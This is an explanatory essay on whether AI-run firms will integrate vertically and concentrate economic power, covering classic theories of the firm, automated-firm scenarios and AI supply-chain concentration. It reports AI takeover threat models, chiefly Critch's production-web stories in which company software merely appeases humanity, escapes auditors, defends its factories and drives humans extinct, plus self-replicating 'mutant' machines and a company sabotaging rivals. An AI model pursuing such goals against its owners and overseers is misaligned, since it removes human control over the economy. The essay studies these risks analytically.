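# AI-Run Firms, Vertical Integration and the Concentration of Economic Power

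## What an AI-run firm is, and why firms make some things and buy others

An AI-run firm is one where AI agents make the strategic and daily decisions, whoever legally owns it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as buying, hiring, writing code or sending messages. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such firms would remain ordinary competitors or come to own much of the economy. The disagreement depends heavily on an older question in economics about why a company makes some of the things it needs and buys the rest.

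This section uses a washing machine as its example. A mine digs copper ore, a component maker winds the copper into electric motors, an assembler builds the motors into washing machines, and a retailer sells the machines to households. The example leaves out the smelter, the wire mill and many other suppliers in a real chain. Upstream means nearer to raw inputs and downstream means nearer to the final customer, so the motor maker is downstream of the mine and upstream of the assembler.

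Vertical integration is one firm's ownership of successive stages of a supply chain. The assembler can integrate by buying the motor maker, or by building its own motor factory, hiring engineers and no longer placing orders. The second route is internal growth, which means expanding by building or copying capacity without acquiring another company. Both routes can produce much the same firm, but the law treats them differently because merger control, the official review of acquisitions, does not cover a company building a factory.

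### Using AI, run by AI, owned by nobody

If the retailer's software forecasts demand and a human buyer reads the forecast and decides how many washing machines to order, the retailer is a firm that uses AI. If AI agents pick the suppliers, set the prices, hire and dismiss the staff and decide whether to open a branch in the next town, while a family holds all the shares and can switch the agents off, it is an AI-run firm with human owners. An ownerless firm is an AI-run firm that no human owns or can direct. The retailer would become one if there were no family behind it and its profits built up in accounts that only the agents controlled.

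People often treat all of these as one thing. The line between using AI and being run by it is blurry. A human buyer who approves every recommendation without reading it is only nominally in charge, and an outsider would struggle to tell that buyer from a diligent one. Whether anybody owns the firm is usually clearer, and it matters more for arguments about power, because courts can give orders to an owner and tax offices can bill one.

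Many firms use AI, but the known cases of firms run by AI all have people behind them. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes the nearest example, a small shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. An AI agent named Luna decides what the shop stocks, what it charges and how it operates from day to day, and it hires the employees. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage on its own. Stocking, pricing and hiring are a good part of a shopkeeper's work, though not the whole of strategy.

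As far as anyone has reported, ownerless firms exist only as proposals, and even the proposals still involve a human. Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, has a draft law for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports that such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial. The plan would still need a single human (Cawley, 2026, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*). According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the draft in the state legislature as of 19 November 2026.

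Argentina's government has gone further, with a bill for "non-human corporations" in which human shareholders are optional. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, looked past the headline. Even the most autonomous format in the bill needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. A representative whose signature the company needs can presumably withhold it, so this would be a firm without owners but not quite an ownerless firm in the strict sense. The measure was still a bill in late September, when experts in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) attacked it as a leap into the void. (Legal personhood, the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's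 own name, raises questions of its own.)

A firm without employees can still have owners. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Davis (2026) imagines an "algorithmic corporation" with no staff, but its goal is shareholder value, so it has shareholders. The lack of reported ownerless firms is also not strong evidence that none exist, because American states make it easy to set up an anonymous company and an ownerless firm would have good reason to avoid publicity. Davis cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argued that an algorithm in control of an anonymous company could exercise the company's rights as its own.

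### Why the economy is not one firm

If one owner can run both the motor factory and the assembly line, why not also the mine, the shops and everything else? Coase (1937) asked in *The Nature of the Firm*, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" Textbooks of his day said that prices coordinate the economy, with resources moving to wherever they fetch the most. Inside a firm, however, a worker changes departments because a manager orders it. Coase had therefore started with the opposite question of why firms exist at all if prices coordinate production so well.

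Coase answered that using the market has costs. A buyer has to discover the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. Economists now call the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them transaction costs. A firm replaces many such contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. But directing people also has costs. Coase thought that as a firm takes on more activities, each new one becomes harder to organise, managers put resources to the wrong use more often, and some inputs may become more expensive because people prefer the advantages of a small firm. So a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

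Invented figures for the washing-machine chain can illustrate Coase's rule for when a firm stops bringing work in-house. Suppose each motor order costs the assembler £500 in staff time to collect quotes, haggle and check deliveries. Coordinating the same batch through its own motor department would take £300 of managers' time, so the assembler brings motors in-house if production costs are equal. It then does the same with pumps, which cost £400 to coordinate. By the time it gets to door seals and circuit boards, its managers are overseeing unfamiliar trades in scattered places, and the next item would cost £550 to organise in-house. The assembler buys that item because ordering it costs only £500.

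Coase also applied this rule to new technology. In a footnote, he wrote that most inventions change both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of buying from others, and that the effect on firm size depends on which falls further. The telephone, for example, makes it cheaper to run a distant factory, which favours larger firms, but it also makes it cheaper to get quotes from suppliers, which favours smaller ones. The same holds for AI agents. An agent that can supervise a motor factory around the clock can presumably also compare five hundred motor suppliers quickly, so we can't tell whether AI will make firms larger or smaller just from the fact that it reduces coordination costs.

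A weakness of Coase's account is that an inventive enough economist can explain any arrangement after the fact by finding some transaction cost. Oliver Williamson spent much of his career trying to draw predictions from the idea. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he argued that the most important factor is whether a trade depends on specific assets, meaning equipment, skills or locations that lose value in any other use. Ordinary buying and selling works well when assets are generic, because either side can trade with someone else. But buyer and supplier come to depend on each other when assets are specific. No contract can cover every event, and when something large and unexpected happens, one side may exploit the other's dependence.

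Suppose the assembler invites twelve motor makers to bid, picks the cheapest, and designs its drum and frame around that firm's motor. A year later orders surge, and the motor maker says it can deliver the extra motors only at a price 20 per cent higher. None of the other eleven bidders makes a motor that fits, so the assembler has to negotiate with its current supplier. The motor maker is also vulnerable if it bought special tooling for this one customer, because the assembler can threaten to leave. Common ownership solves the problem by letting a single boss settle the dispute. A cheaper remedy is to design the washing machine for a standard motor and accept somewhat worse performance.

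Williamson reports that by 2006 researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of this version of the theory, transaction cost economics, and that the results broadly supported it. The firms in these tests were managed by people.

Williamson argued that integration stops because it weakens incentives even as it improves coordination. If an assembler could buy its motor maker, leave it exactly as it was, and step in only when coordination would bring a gain, the combined firm would never do worse than the two separate firms, and repeating the step could combine the entire economy into a single company. But nobody can enforce the promises this requires. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift the motor division's profits elsewhere. The division's managers no longer keep what they earn and may take less care of machines they no longer own. The owner will also be tempted to interfere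 when doing so benefits the owner but not the firm as a whole, and internal politics increases as the firm grows.

Much of this argument rests on human failings, which is why AI has revived it. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest that the obstacles to a firm's unlimited growth seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. People can pass on only some of what they know, and most dislike work, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and developers can, in principle, design them not to shirk. Designing them that way may be hard in practice; Hadfield and Koh also warn that nobody can be sure what today's agents are optimising. An owner who replaced managers with such agents would therefore exchange a familiar problem for a less familiar one.

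The remaining classic theory, developed by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart and later by Hart and John Moore, explains ownership through the gaps in contracts. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything it leaves out. Owning an asset means holding the residual control rights, so the owner decides how the asset is used in situations no contract covers. Somebody must hold these rights, and one party can gain them only if another loses them.

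In the motor example, the contract fixes quantity, power and price for ten years. In year six the government limits washing machine noise, which the contract doesn't cover, and quiet motors cost more to make. The motor maker owns the factory, so it decides which motors to produce and can charge a high price for the change. If the assembler had bought the factory beforehand, it could order quiet motors and replace a manager who refused. But buying the factory also weakens the manager's incentives. If she thinks of a way to wind coils with less copper, she needs permission to try it, and her boss may take most of the benefit. She therefore has less reason to look for such ideas than if she owned the factory and could keep the gain. Integration is worthwhile when the improvement in the assembler's incentive to invest matters more than the loss in the manager's.

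*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), where the original example is a power plant beside a coal mine, explains how this account differs from the earlier ones. Williamson mostly worried about wasteful bargaining after things go wrong. In the models of Grossman, Hart and Moore, the bargaining goes smoothly, and the damage comes earlier, because the assembler foresees the squeeze and never designs its machine around the better motor. These models also focus on control over physical and other non-human assets, whereas Coase and Williamson focused on authority over people. So buying the motor factory is worth little if its manager is indispensable, because she can still hold out for a huge salary as an employee.

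The owner of an AI-run firm who can replace one agent with another has little to fear from any of them. But if only one AI company can supply agents good enough to run the factory, that company is in the position of the indispensable manager, and owning the factory gives much less protection. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) also applies the same theory, using a formal model in which AI turns a local manager's know-how into something headquarters can own, and predicts larger firms.

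A firm can also control a supply chain without owning it. Davis points to Apple, which has outside vendors make its parts and Foxconn do the final assembly. Apple sends engineers into the component factories and keeps several vendors competing for each part. This gives it most of the control an owner would have, at a lower cost.

### Size, market share, market power and political power

AI-run firms may not be powerful even if they become big. Size is measured by revenue, assets or staff. Market share is a firm's portion of the sales in one market, so it depends on how that market is defined. Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing the business to rivals. Political power is the ability to shape what governments do.

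A firm can have one of these without the others. The copper mine may be the largest company in its province and still have no market power, because buyers can get copper elsewhere and will not pay it 5 per cent more than the world price. If it provides a third of the province's tax revenue, though, ministers will listen to its director. The only appliance shop on a remote island is tiny but can overcharge for years. An assembler with 60 per cent of national washing-machine sales may be unable to raise its price if foreign makers are ready to supply the same buyers.

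Vertical integration by itself makes a firm larger without changing its market share. If an assembler with a tenth of the washing-machine market buys its motor supplier, it gains staff and factories but still has a tenth of the market. Buying a rival assembler of equal size would give it a fifth. Coase called any joining of two firms' activities under one head a "combination", and used "integration" only when the two had been trading with each other. Integration can still affect market power indirectly, for instance if the assembler refuses to supply motors to its rivals, which is called foreclosure. It can also lower prices by removing a markup.

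Hadfield and Koh point out in passing that a firm can be large without having market power, and can have market power without leaving consumers worse off. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that political power can follow when economic power becomes centralised. We therefore need a further argument to get from a prediction about firm size to a conclusion about prices, and another to reach a conclusion about governments.

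AI-run firms make size harder to measure, and headcount was already a poor guide. By Davis's figures, the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. A firm that used AI agents as managers and contractors to do the physical work could have enormous revenue and almost nobody on its payroll.

### Three expectations

Some people think AI agents will organise production so much better than human managers that AI-run firms will absorb their suppliers and displace human-run competitors, possibly until no person controls these firms. Others think power will go to the owners of the leading AI companies, since everyone else would depend on those companies for agents. Others expect markets to stay competitive and some firms to shrink, because agents also make it cheaper to buy from other firms.

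Some of their disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI systems can run a whole business yet and whether they make it cheaper to own a supplier than to buy from one. They also disagree about when an integrated firm can shut out its rivals, and whether AI-run firms would keep serving their owners and customers. If the answers are bad, the remaining question is how much competition law and the rules on ownership, liability and tax could still help.

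## The case that AI-run firms will absorb their suppliers and displace human-run rivals

People who expect AI-run firms to displace human-run ones imagine it happening in two different ways. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagined many automated companies dealing with one another until they need nobody else. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined a company that can copy its best workers so cheaply that it has little reason to buy anything from outside. Vertical integration follows from Patel's scenario but mostly not from Critch's, though human-run firms could go out of business in either.

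### The production web

Critch uses the term "production web" for a network of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from outside. Critch told four versions of a story about such a web, and all four end in human extinction with no single company or AI system to blame.

The basic version begins with software that reads a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it manage their staff directly and even settle quarrels between colleagues. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that hold back lose ground to competitors that use it. This can happen without anyone wanting a fully automated economy. In a later retelling, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies automate one department at a time to become more efficient.

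In the next stage, companies that are more automated increasingly trade with each other because they fill orders faster and can negotiate more deals at once. A small economy forms among companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. In the washing-machine supply chain, suppose the assembler's agent asks for 10,000 motors. An automated motor maker checks the price and stock of copper and makes a firm offer in two seconds. A human-run motor maker offers an equally good price days later, but by then the assembler has planned its production around the first offer.

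Eventually these companies cover enough of the economy to supply one another without outside inputs. Within a few years most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages. Customers do well too, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But because banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. The low prices also make it hard to bring a competition case, since the legal test is harm to consumers.

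Training has left the companies' software with roughly the goal of producing as much as possible. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". (Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that companies loyal to their owners would drift in this way.) By the time people are sure whether the companies are serving them, they depend on the factories for basic needs and can't overcome the factories' defences. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

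Critch changed the details from version to version to show how little they matter. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries must relax theirs or decline. In the fastest version, software agents begin by brokering deals in a new digital currency. One of them does well on the stock market, buys controlling shares in many large real estate companies and builds free homes, which pleases the public. Early in the second year, three such agents begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. This is the only version in which buying other companies matters much.

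*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, revised the story again. In this version, some companies insist on keeping human workers, can't match their rivals' prices and close. Freight companies join the web. The software learns its goals by imitating business leaders, so it pursues size, market share and status as well as profit. The ending is also less certain. People may shut the web down, which would cause decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine, or they may end up at war with the companies.

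Competitive pressure to produce drives every version of this scenario. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever people or machines carry out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if different people take the lead and some wander off and have to catch up. If the economy works like this, making one company behave well would achieve little because a less careful rival would take its business.

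The stories are useful mainly for showing what the prediction assumes, that speed matters a great deal in trade and that nobody manages to slow the process down. Their shared ending is not evidence that the real economy would end the same way, because Critch chose the events. Critch still held to the prediction three years later. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) describes the most likely path to extinction as the gradual automation of industries that could together sustain an economy without people, and gives a 44 per cent probability to such a process between 2030 and 2040.

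### Companies that copy their best workers

Patel asked how a company would work if AI systems that could do basically any human job filled every post, from shop-floor worker to chief executive. Patel was only 25 per cent confident that the answer was even roughly right.

A company today has to find, hire and train talented people. An AI-run firm could instead train one excellent AI engineer and run as many copies as it could afford computers for, each with the same skill and judgement. Because the cost of training would be spread over thousands of copies, the firm could afford to train the original very thoroughly. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. In Patel's account, management would change even more. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which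 could plan every product, check every code change and conduct every negotiation.

The copies would also pool what they learned. A human chief executive sees filtered reports, but Patel imagines a central AI executive, "mega-Sundar", that sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs their experience. Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one post, because a single strategic insight could be worth billions. Patel thinks such a firm would have no internal principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. (Patel expects the same problem to get worse between the AI executives and the shareholders.)

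Part of this argument comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Some companies stay much more efficient than their rivals for a long time without replacing them. Gwern's answer is that evolution needs copying as well as variation and selection. Companies vary and markets select among them, but companies can't be copied because they consist of people. Unlike a bacterium's clone, a new division may lack all the qualities that made its parent successful, and an acquired company keeps its old character. Fast-food chains do copy their restaurants thousands of times, so routines seem easier to reproduce than the judgement of the people who designed them. With AI agents, firms could copy that judgement too.

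Patel then asks why such a firm would pay another firm's markup. Suppose a motor costs £50 to make and the supplier charges £60. A human-run assembler may pay the extra £10 because hiring and managing its own team of motor engineers would cost more. An AI-run assembler could copy the AI engineers it already has. If it can make the motor for £55, including the cost of the factory, it saves £5 on every machine and can undercut rivals that still buy their motors. It can then make the same calculation for copper wire, steel and delivery. Patel wonders whether the first firm to automate everything would become a conglomerate that takes over the whole economy.

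Patel expects much larger firms but does not think that a single "gigafirm" is inevitable, partly because a firm still needs profits and losses to correct its plans. Patel also points out that a car company could clone an engineer as good as Tesla's but couldn't get Tesla's self-driving software, or the driving records behind it, without stealing them. Similarly, our assembler can copy a good engineer, but its motor supplier owns thirty years of records on why motors fail. If those records matter, the assembler has to keep buying motors or buy the supplier, so acquisitions might matter more than the ability to copy engineers suggests. The assembler also can't copy a factory, so it still has to pay for land and machinery and wait for them.

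### The argument in seven steps

The whole case rests on roughly these premises:

1. AI agents become able to do nearly all the work of a company, including running it (technology).
2. A firm can copy a skilled agent or team for the price of computing power, and can pool what the copies learn (technology).
3. Coordinating agents costs so little that a firm no longer becomes less efficient as it grows (cost).
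4. For most inputs, making them in-house therefore costs less than paying a supplier (cost).
5. Dealing with an automated firm is quicker and cheaper than dealing with a human-run one (cost).
6. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and must automate or close (competition).
7. No rival, owner or government stops the leading firms in time (competition).

Premises 4 and 5 are in tension. If automated firms can trade at almost no cost, the assembler has less reason to own its motor supplier, as Coase's example of the telephone would suggest. A conglomerate that owns everything could arise only if in-house production kept its advantage even when outside suppliers were automated too. A production web does not depend on premise 4.

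The most precise treatment of premise 3 is a formal model by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, who work at Google DeepMind. They separate competence, which is how good workers are at their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. A growing firm can divide its work more finely, which raises output per worker, but it also loses more to meetings and garbled handovers. In their worked example, the number of workers at which output per worker peaks is

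best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score of the firm's workers. A score of 0.75 gives a best size of six. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size because a larger firm always produces more per worker, and in a large enough market nearly all production ends up in one giant AI firm. Competence doesn't appear in the formula. Brilliant agents that coordinate no better than people would make firms more productive without making the best size any larger.

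Human-run firms can disappear before giant firms appear. In one run of the model, Imas and colleagues hold AI competence fixed and gradually improve AI coordination. All twelve human specialists have work until the AI coordination score reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human-only ones even at the lowest wage people will accept, and all twelve specialists lose their work. By the formula above, an AI firm with that score works best with about eleven members. The human firms therefore lose to small competitors, which fits Critch's picture better than Patel's.

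The model is less favourable to the case in other ways. When AI coordination passes 1, human firms can still survive in niche markets too small for a giant to exploit its size. Firms in the model also break even, because an entrant would replace any that overcharged, so the giant earns no monopoly profit. And since every firm makes the same finished product, the giant is a very large producer of that product, such as washing machines, and does not own suppliers such as copper mines. Imas and colleagues stress that their results follow from assumptions and are not forecasts, and that today's AI agents still coordinate poorly.

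Hadfield and Koh cite a model that is more relevant to suppliers, by Chen, Elliott and Koh, in which companies can merge or split. In the model, as it becomes cheaper to keep very different skills in one company, and as different industries come to value the same skills, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that span many industries. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that agents could generate training data as they work, which would improve the agents and lower the firm's costs further. That would give large firms an advantage over small ones even if both started with the same agents.

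The premises about competition have less support. Premise 6 is plausible where price and speed decide who gets the order, and less so where customers want to deal with a person. The support for premise 7 is mostly the stories' account of countries competing for automated companies. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, governments offer these companies tax incentives because the companies bring in large revenues without needing schools or hospitals. Trials of AI-run businesses can test premise 1, but a small trial can't show whether governments would act.

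### One conglomerate or a closed network

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, describes how one firm could end up owning everything. In its scenario, everyone has access to the same powerful AI and tells it to earn the highest possible return. Some of these AI agents get ahead, partly by luck, and set prices just low enough to keep newcomers out. The agent whose wealth is growing fastest reinvests in the next-best market or merges with the firm already there. It never becomes too big to manage because it can copy itself. In the end, a single conglomerate owns everything worth owning, and its human shareholders hold very unequal stakes.

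Compounding could turn a modest advantage into this result. Suppose two conglomerates start out equal and reinvest everything, with one earning 30 per cent a year and the other 20 per cent. The faster one has 83 per cent of their combined wealth after 20 years and 98 per cent after 50. But it has to keep earning higher returns for decades, and it isn't clear why it would. The post assumes that smart agents reach similar conclusions about where to invest, which would tend to make their returns similar, and it accepts that even superintelligent AI probably couldn't predict returns precisely.

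The other possible ending is a set of separate firms that trade only with each other. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which Critch credits as a forerunner, reduces the idea to two companies. One buys steel to make mining robots, and the other buys mining robots to produce steel. They could supply each other and expand forever even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. Alexander didn't expect the future to look like this, and he doubted that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to companies that sold to people, and nobody had a reason to pay for a loop that served no one.

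An economic model by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh describe, suggests how the accident might happen. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines tend to make more than one copy of themselves. In every stable outcome the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Nobody has to plan or pay for this outcome, but it depends on buyers being unable to reliably tell the mutants from machines that work as intended.

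Only the conglomerate is vertically integrated in the legal sense. In a closed network, the mine, the motor factory and the assembly line can each have their own shareholders, and every order is an ordinary sale between separate companies. An official who looked only at ownership might see a healthy market with many firms.

A human-run motor maker could lose its business in either case. A conglomerate that buys or builds an assembly line can use its own motors there, and if it also owns the mine, it can supply its own factories with copper first. In the closed network, the assembler's agent takes the quickest good offer and the mine's agent prefers buyers who can settle at once. The closed network is a weaker barrier, since an automated mine would presumably sell copper to anyone who paid enough to make up for the delay. The motor maker could also use an agent to answer enquiries in two seconds.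 To match its rivals' costs, though, it might have to let agents run the factory as well. It would then survive as an AI-run firm, possibly with the same owners.

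## The case that the power will go to the people who own the leading AI companies

The motor maker in the washing-machine chain might survive by letting agents run its factory, but it would need a supplier for those agents. If only a few companies can train good enough agents, those companies can charge the motor maker, its customers and its rivals for them. People who hold this view think ownership of models, chips and energy will decide who has power. They think it matters much less whether the motor maker has human managers, because a human-run factory would have to buy the same agents from the same companies to keep up.

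### Why a few companies might supply everyone

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, set out the economic reasons to expect few suppliers of foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains once on vast amounts of data and then adapts to many tasks. The initial training is expensive. Google's Gemini Ultra used about $130 million of computing in 2023. Adapting a model to a particular use costs far less, and running it costs very little. When they wrote, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 syllables of text, which was probably close to its own cost.

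This cost structure favours large developers. To use invented figures, if training costs £1 billion, a developer with a million customers has to recover £1,000 from each, while one with 100 million needs only £10. A newcomer with an equally good model can't match that price until it is nearly as big. Economists call this an economy of scale. Foundation models also have economies of scope, meaning that one product can serve many markets. A motor factory can spread its costs only over motors, but an AI developer can spread the cost of one model over checking computer code, planning holidays and giving health advice.

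The cost of entry has also risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the leading models roughly tripled each year for 15 years. As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether it would grow faster than the cost of training.

Their main worry is that the market will tip, as it did with many digital platforms, where years of losses drove out most of the entrants and the survivors then charged monopoly prices. Some of the forces that tipped those markets are weaker in AI, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. But a developer with a better foundation model can use it to build the next one faster, an advantage that platforms lacked, and its lead may widen as long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly.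 Anthropic seems to agree. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing for the company's share sale to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

In 2024 the market for generative AI had not become a monopoly. OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, took 69 per cent of spending at the end of 2023, but by September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running them. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place in a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra saw little reason for concern if competition stayed that fierce.

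An AI company can also earn more than a fee by entering its customers' markets. Google and Microsoft built their models into their own office software. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. In the washing-machine chain, the company that supplies agents to every motor maker could give one of them a newer version six months early, or open its own motor factory. The motor makers' records would again give them some protection, since a model is most useful to a manufacturer after training on such records. The AI company might also have a legal advantage unrelated to efficiency. Korinek and Vipra point out that a human engineer or nurse has to meet licensing and liability rules, while the law often doesn't settle who is liable for an AI system's work.

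Korinek and Vipra write that if models could do any cognitive work, "the market for foundation models would be the entire economy". They call this speculative but worth preparing for. In such an economy, an AI company might end up owning the local know-how that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect headquarters to take over.

### What AI companies own and what they rent

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were vertically integrated to very different degrees. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that Google was already making its own AI chips, renting out computing power, training on YouTube data and putting its models into Gmail.

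Musk's companies integrated mostly through mergers. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, xAI acquired the social network X in March 2025 and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX therefore owns the Grok models, a social network whose posts can be used to train them, and the Colossus data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi. It relies on Tesla, another of Musk's companies, for power storage. Electrek (2026) reports that xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mainly batteries for its data centres. Tesla holds less than 1 per cent of SpaceX, so it counts as an outside supplier even though Musk runs both companies.

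SpaceX has not secured a supply of chips. In March 2026 Musk announced Terafab, a $25 billion chip factory, but Electrek found that the plan was a general framework with no binding terms. According to Particle News's summary of a Reuters report, SpaceX intends to make its own AI processors and has no long-term contracts to buy them.

Downstream, SpaceX bought Cursor, a tool programmers use to write code with AI agents, for $60 billion. The purchase closed in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor had sold access to models from several developers, but by July it was also offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI unit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

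Within two weeks of the purchase, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It also had a commercial reason, since it sells a competing coding agent, Codex. The cutoff didn't happen on schedule. By early December OpenAI had postponed it without setting a new date, and Grok Build's terminal tool also offered models from Anthropic and Google, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX has bought a route to customers, but so far it hasn't closed that route to rival AI companies.

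Anthropic, by contrast, rents almost everything. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Some of its power agreements run for 20 years. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres.

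Anthropic buys computing from SpaceX, a direct competitor. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put the bill at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the agreed computing, and either side can end the arrangement at 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceX could in principle slow Anthropic down by withdrawing, though it would give up about $37 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. Anthropic therefore has less power over its customers than its size suggests, and its computing suppliers may have more power over it.

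Owning shares in an AI company may not bring control of it either. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust meant to oversee it. Ordinary shareholders would have very little say in how the company is run, though they would receive part of its profits.

### Measuring who depends on whom

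In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to record these dependencies systematically. Starting from 36 developers of foundation models, they searched month by month for news reports, press releases and company blogs published between November 2022 and October 2026. A language model then extracted every relationship it found, such as one company supplying chips to another or investing in it. After cleaning, the map has 4,520 organisations and about 37,500 links. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. They could no longer check the sources for four of the others, and the fifth had the wrong status.

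Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links. To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues calculated each company's share of all the links, squared the shares and added them up. One divided by that sum is the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same sum.

| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Links held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
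|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| All company links | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |

These figures count documented relationships, not sales, so they aren't market shares. Cen and colleagues think revenue figures would probably show more concentration. But the search started from 36 model developers, so it was bound to find many links to them. Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, based on the growth in the top tenth's share since the end of 2023. However, the number of equal companies that would give the same level of concentration has also risen, which suggests that concentration is falling.

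The map is more informative about where the chokepoints are. It sorts organisations into clusters that deal mostly with one another and counts how many partners each has outside its own cluster. In computing and hardware, Nvidia has 165 outside partners and AMD, in second place, has 48. In models, OpenAI has 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. By this measure, Nvidia is much further ahead of other hardware companies than OpenAI is of other model suppliers. If sales follow the same pattern, the owners of chip companies may be better placed than the owners of AI developers.

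Dependencies between companies can also weaken. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to strangle it. The map links the two companies in all 48 months, but it also shows OpenAI offering its models through Google's cloud, and one of its sources, from April 2026, describes the partnership as no longer exclusive. A rival can also buy into a company's data supplier. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in June 2025, when Scale AI was also preparing training data for Google.

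### Could one company outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson worked out how far control of the best AI could take a single company, in an appendix to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, published the essay. Davidson called the essay speculative and thought the outcome he described was unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

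The company first needs a monopoly on frontier AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, pull ahead, and then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. By then AI would do far more thinking than people do, so the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive labour.

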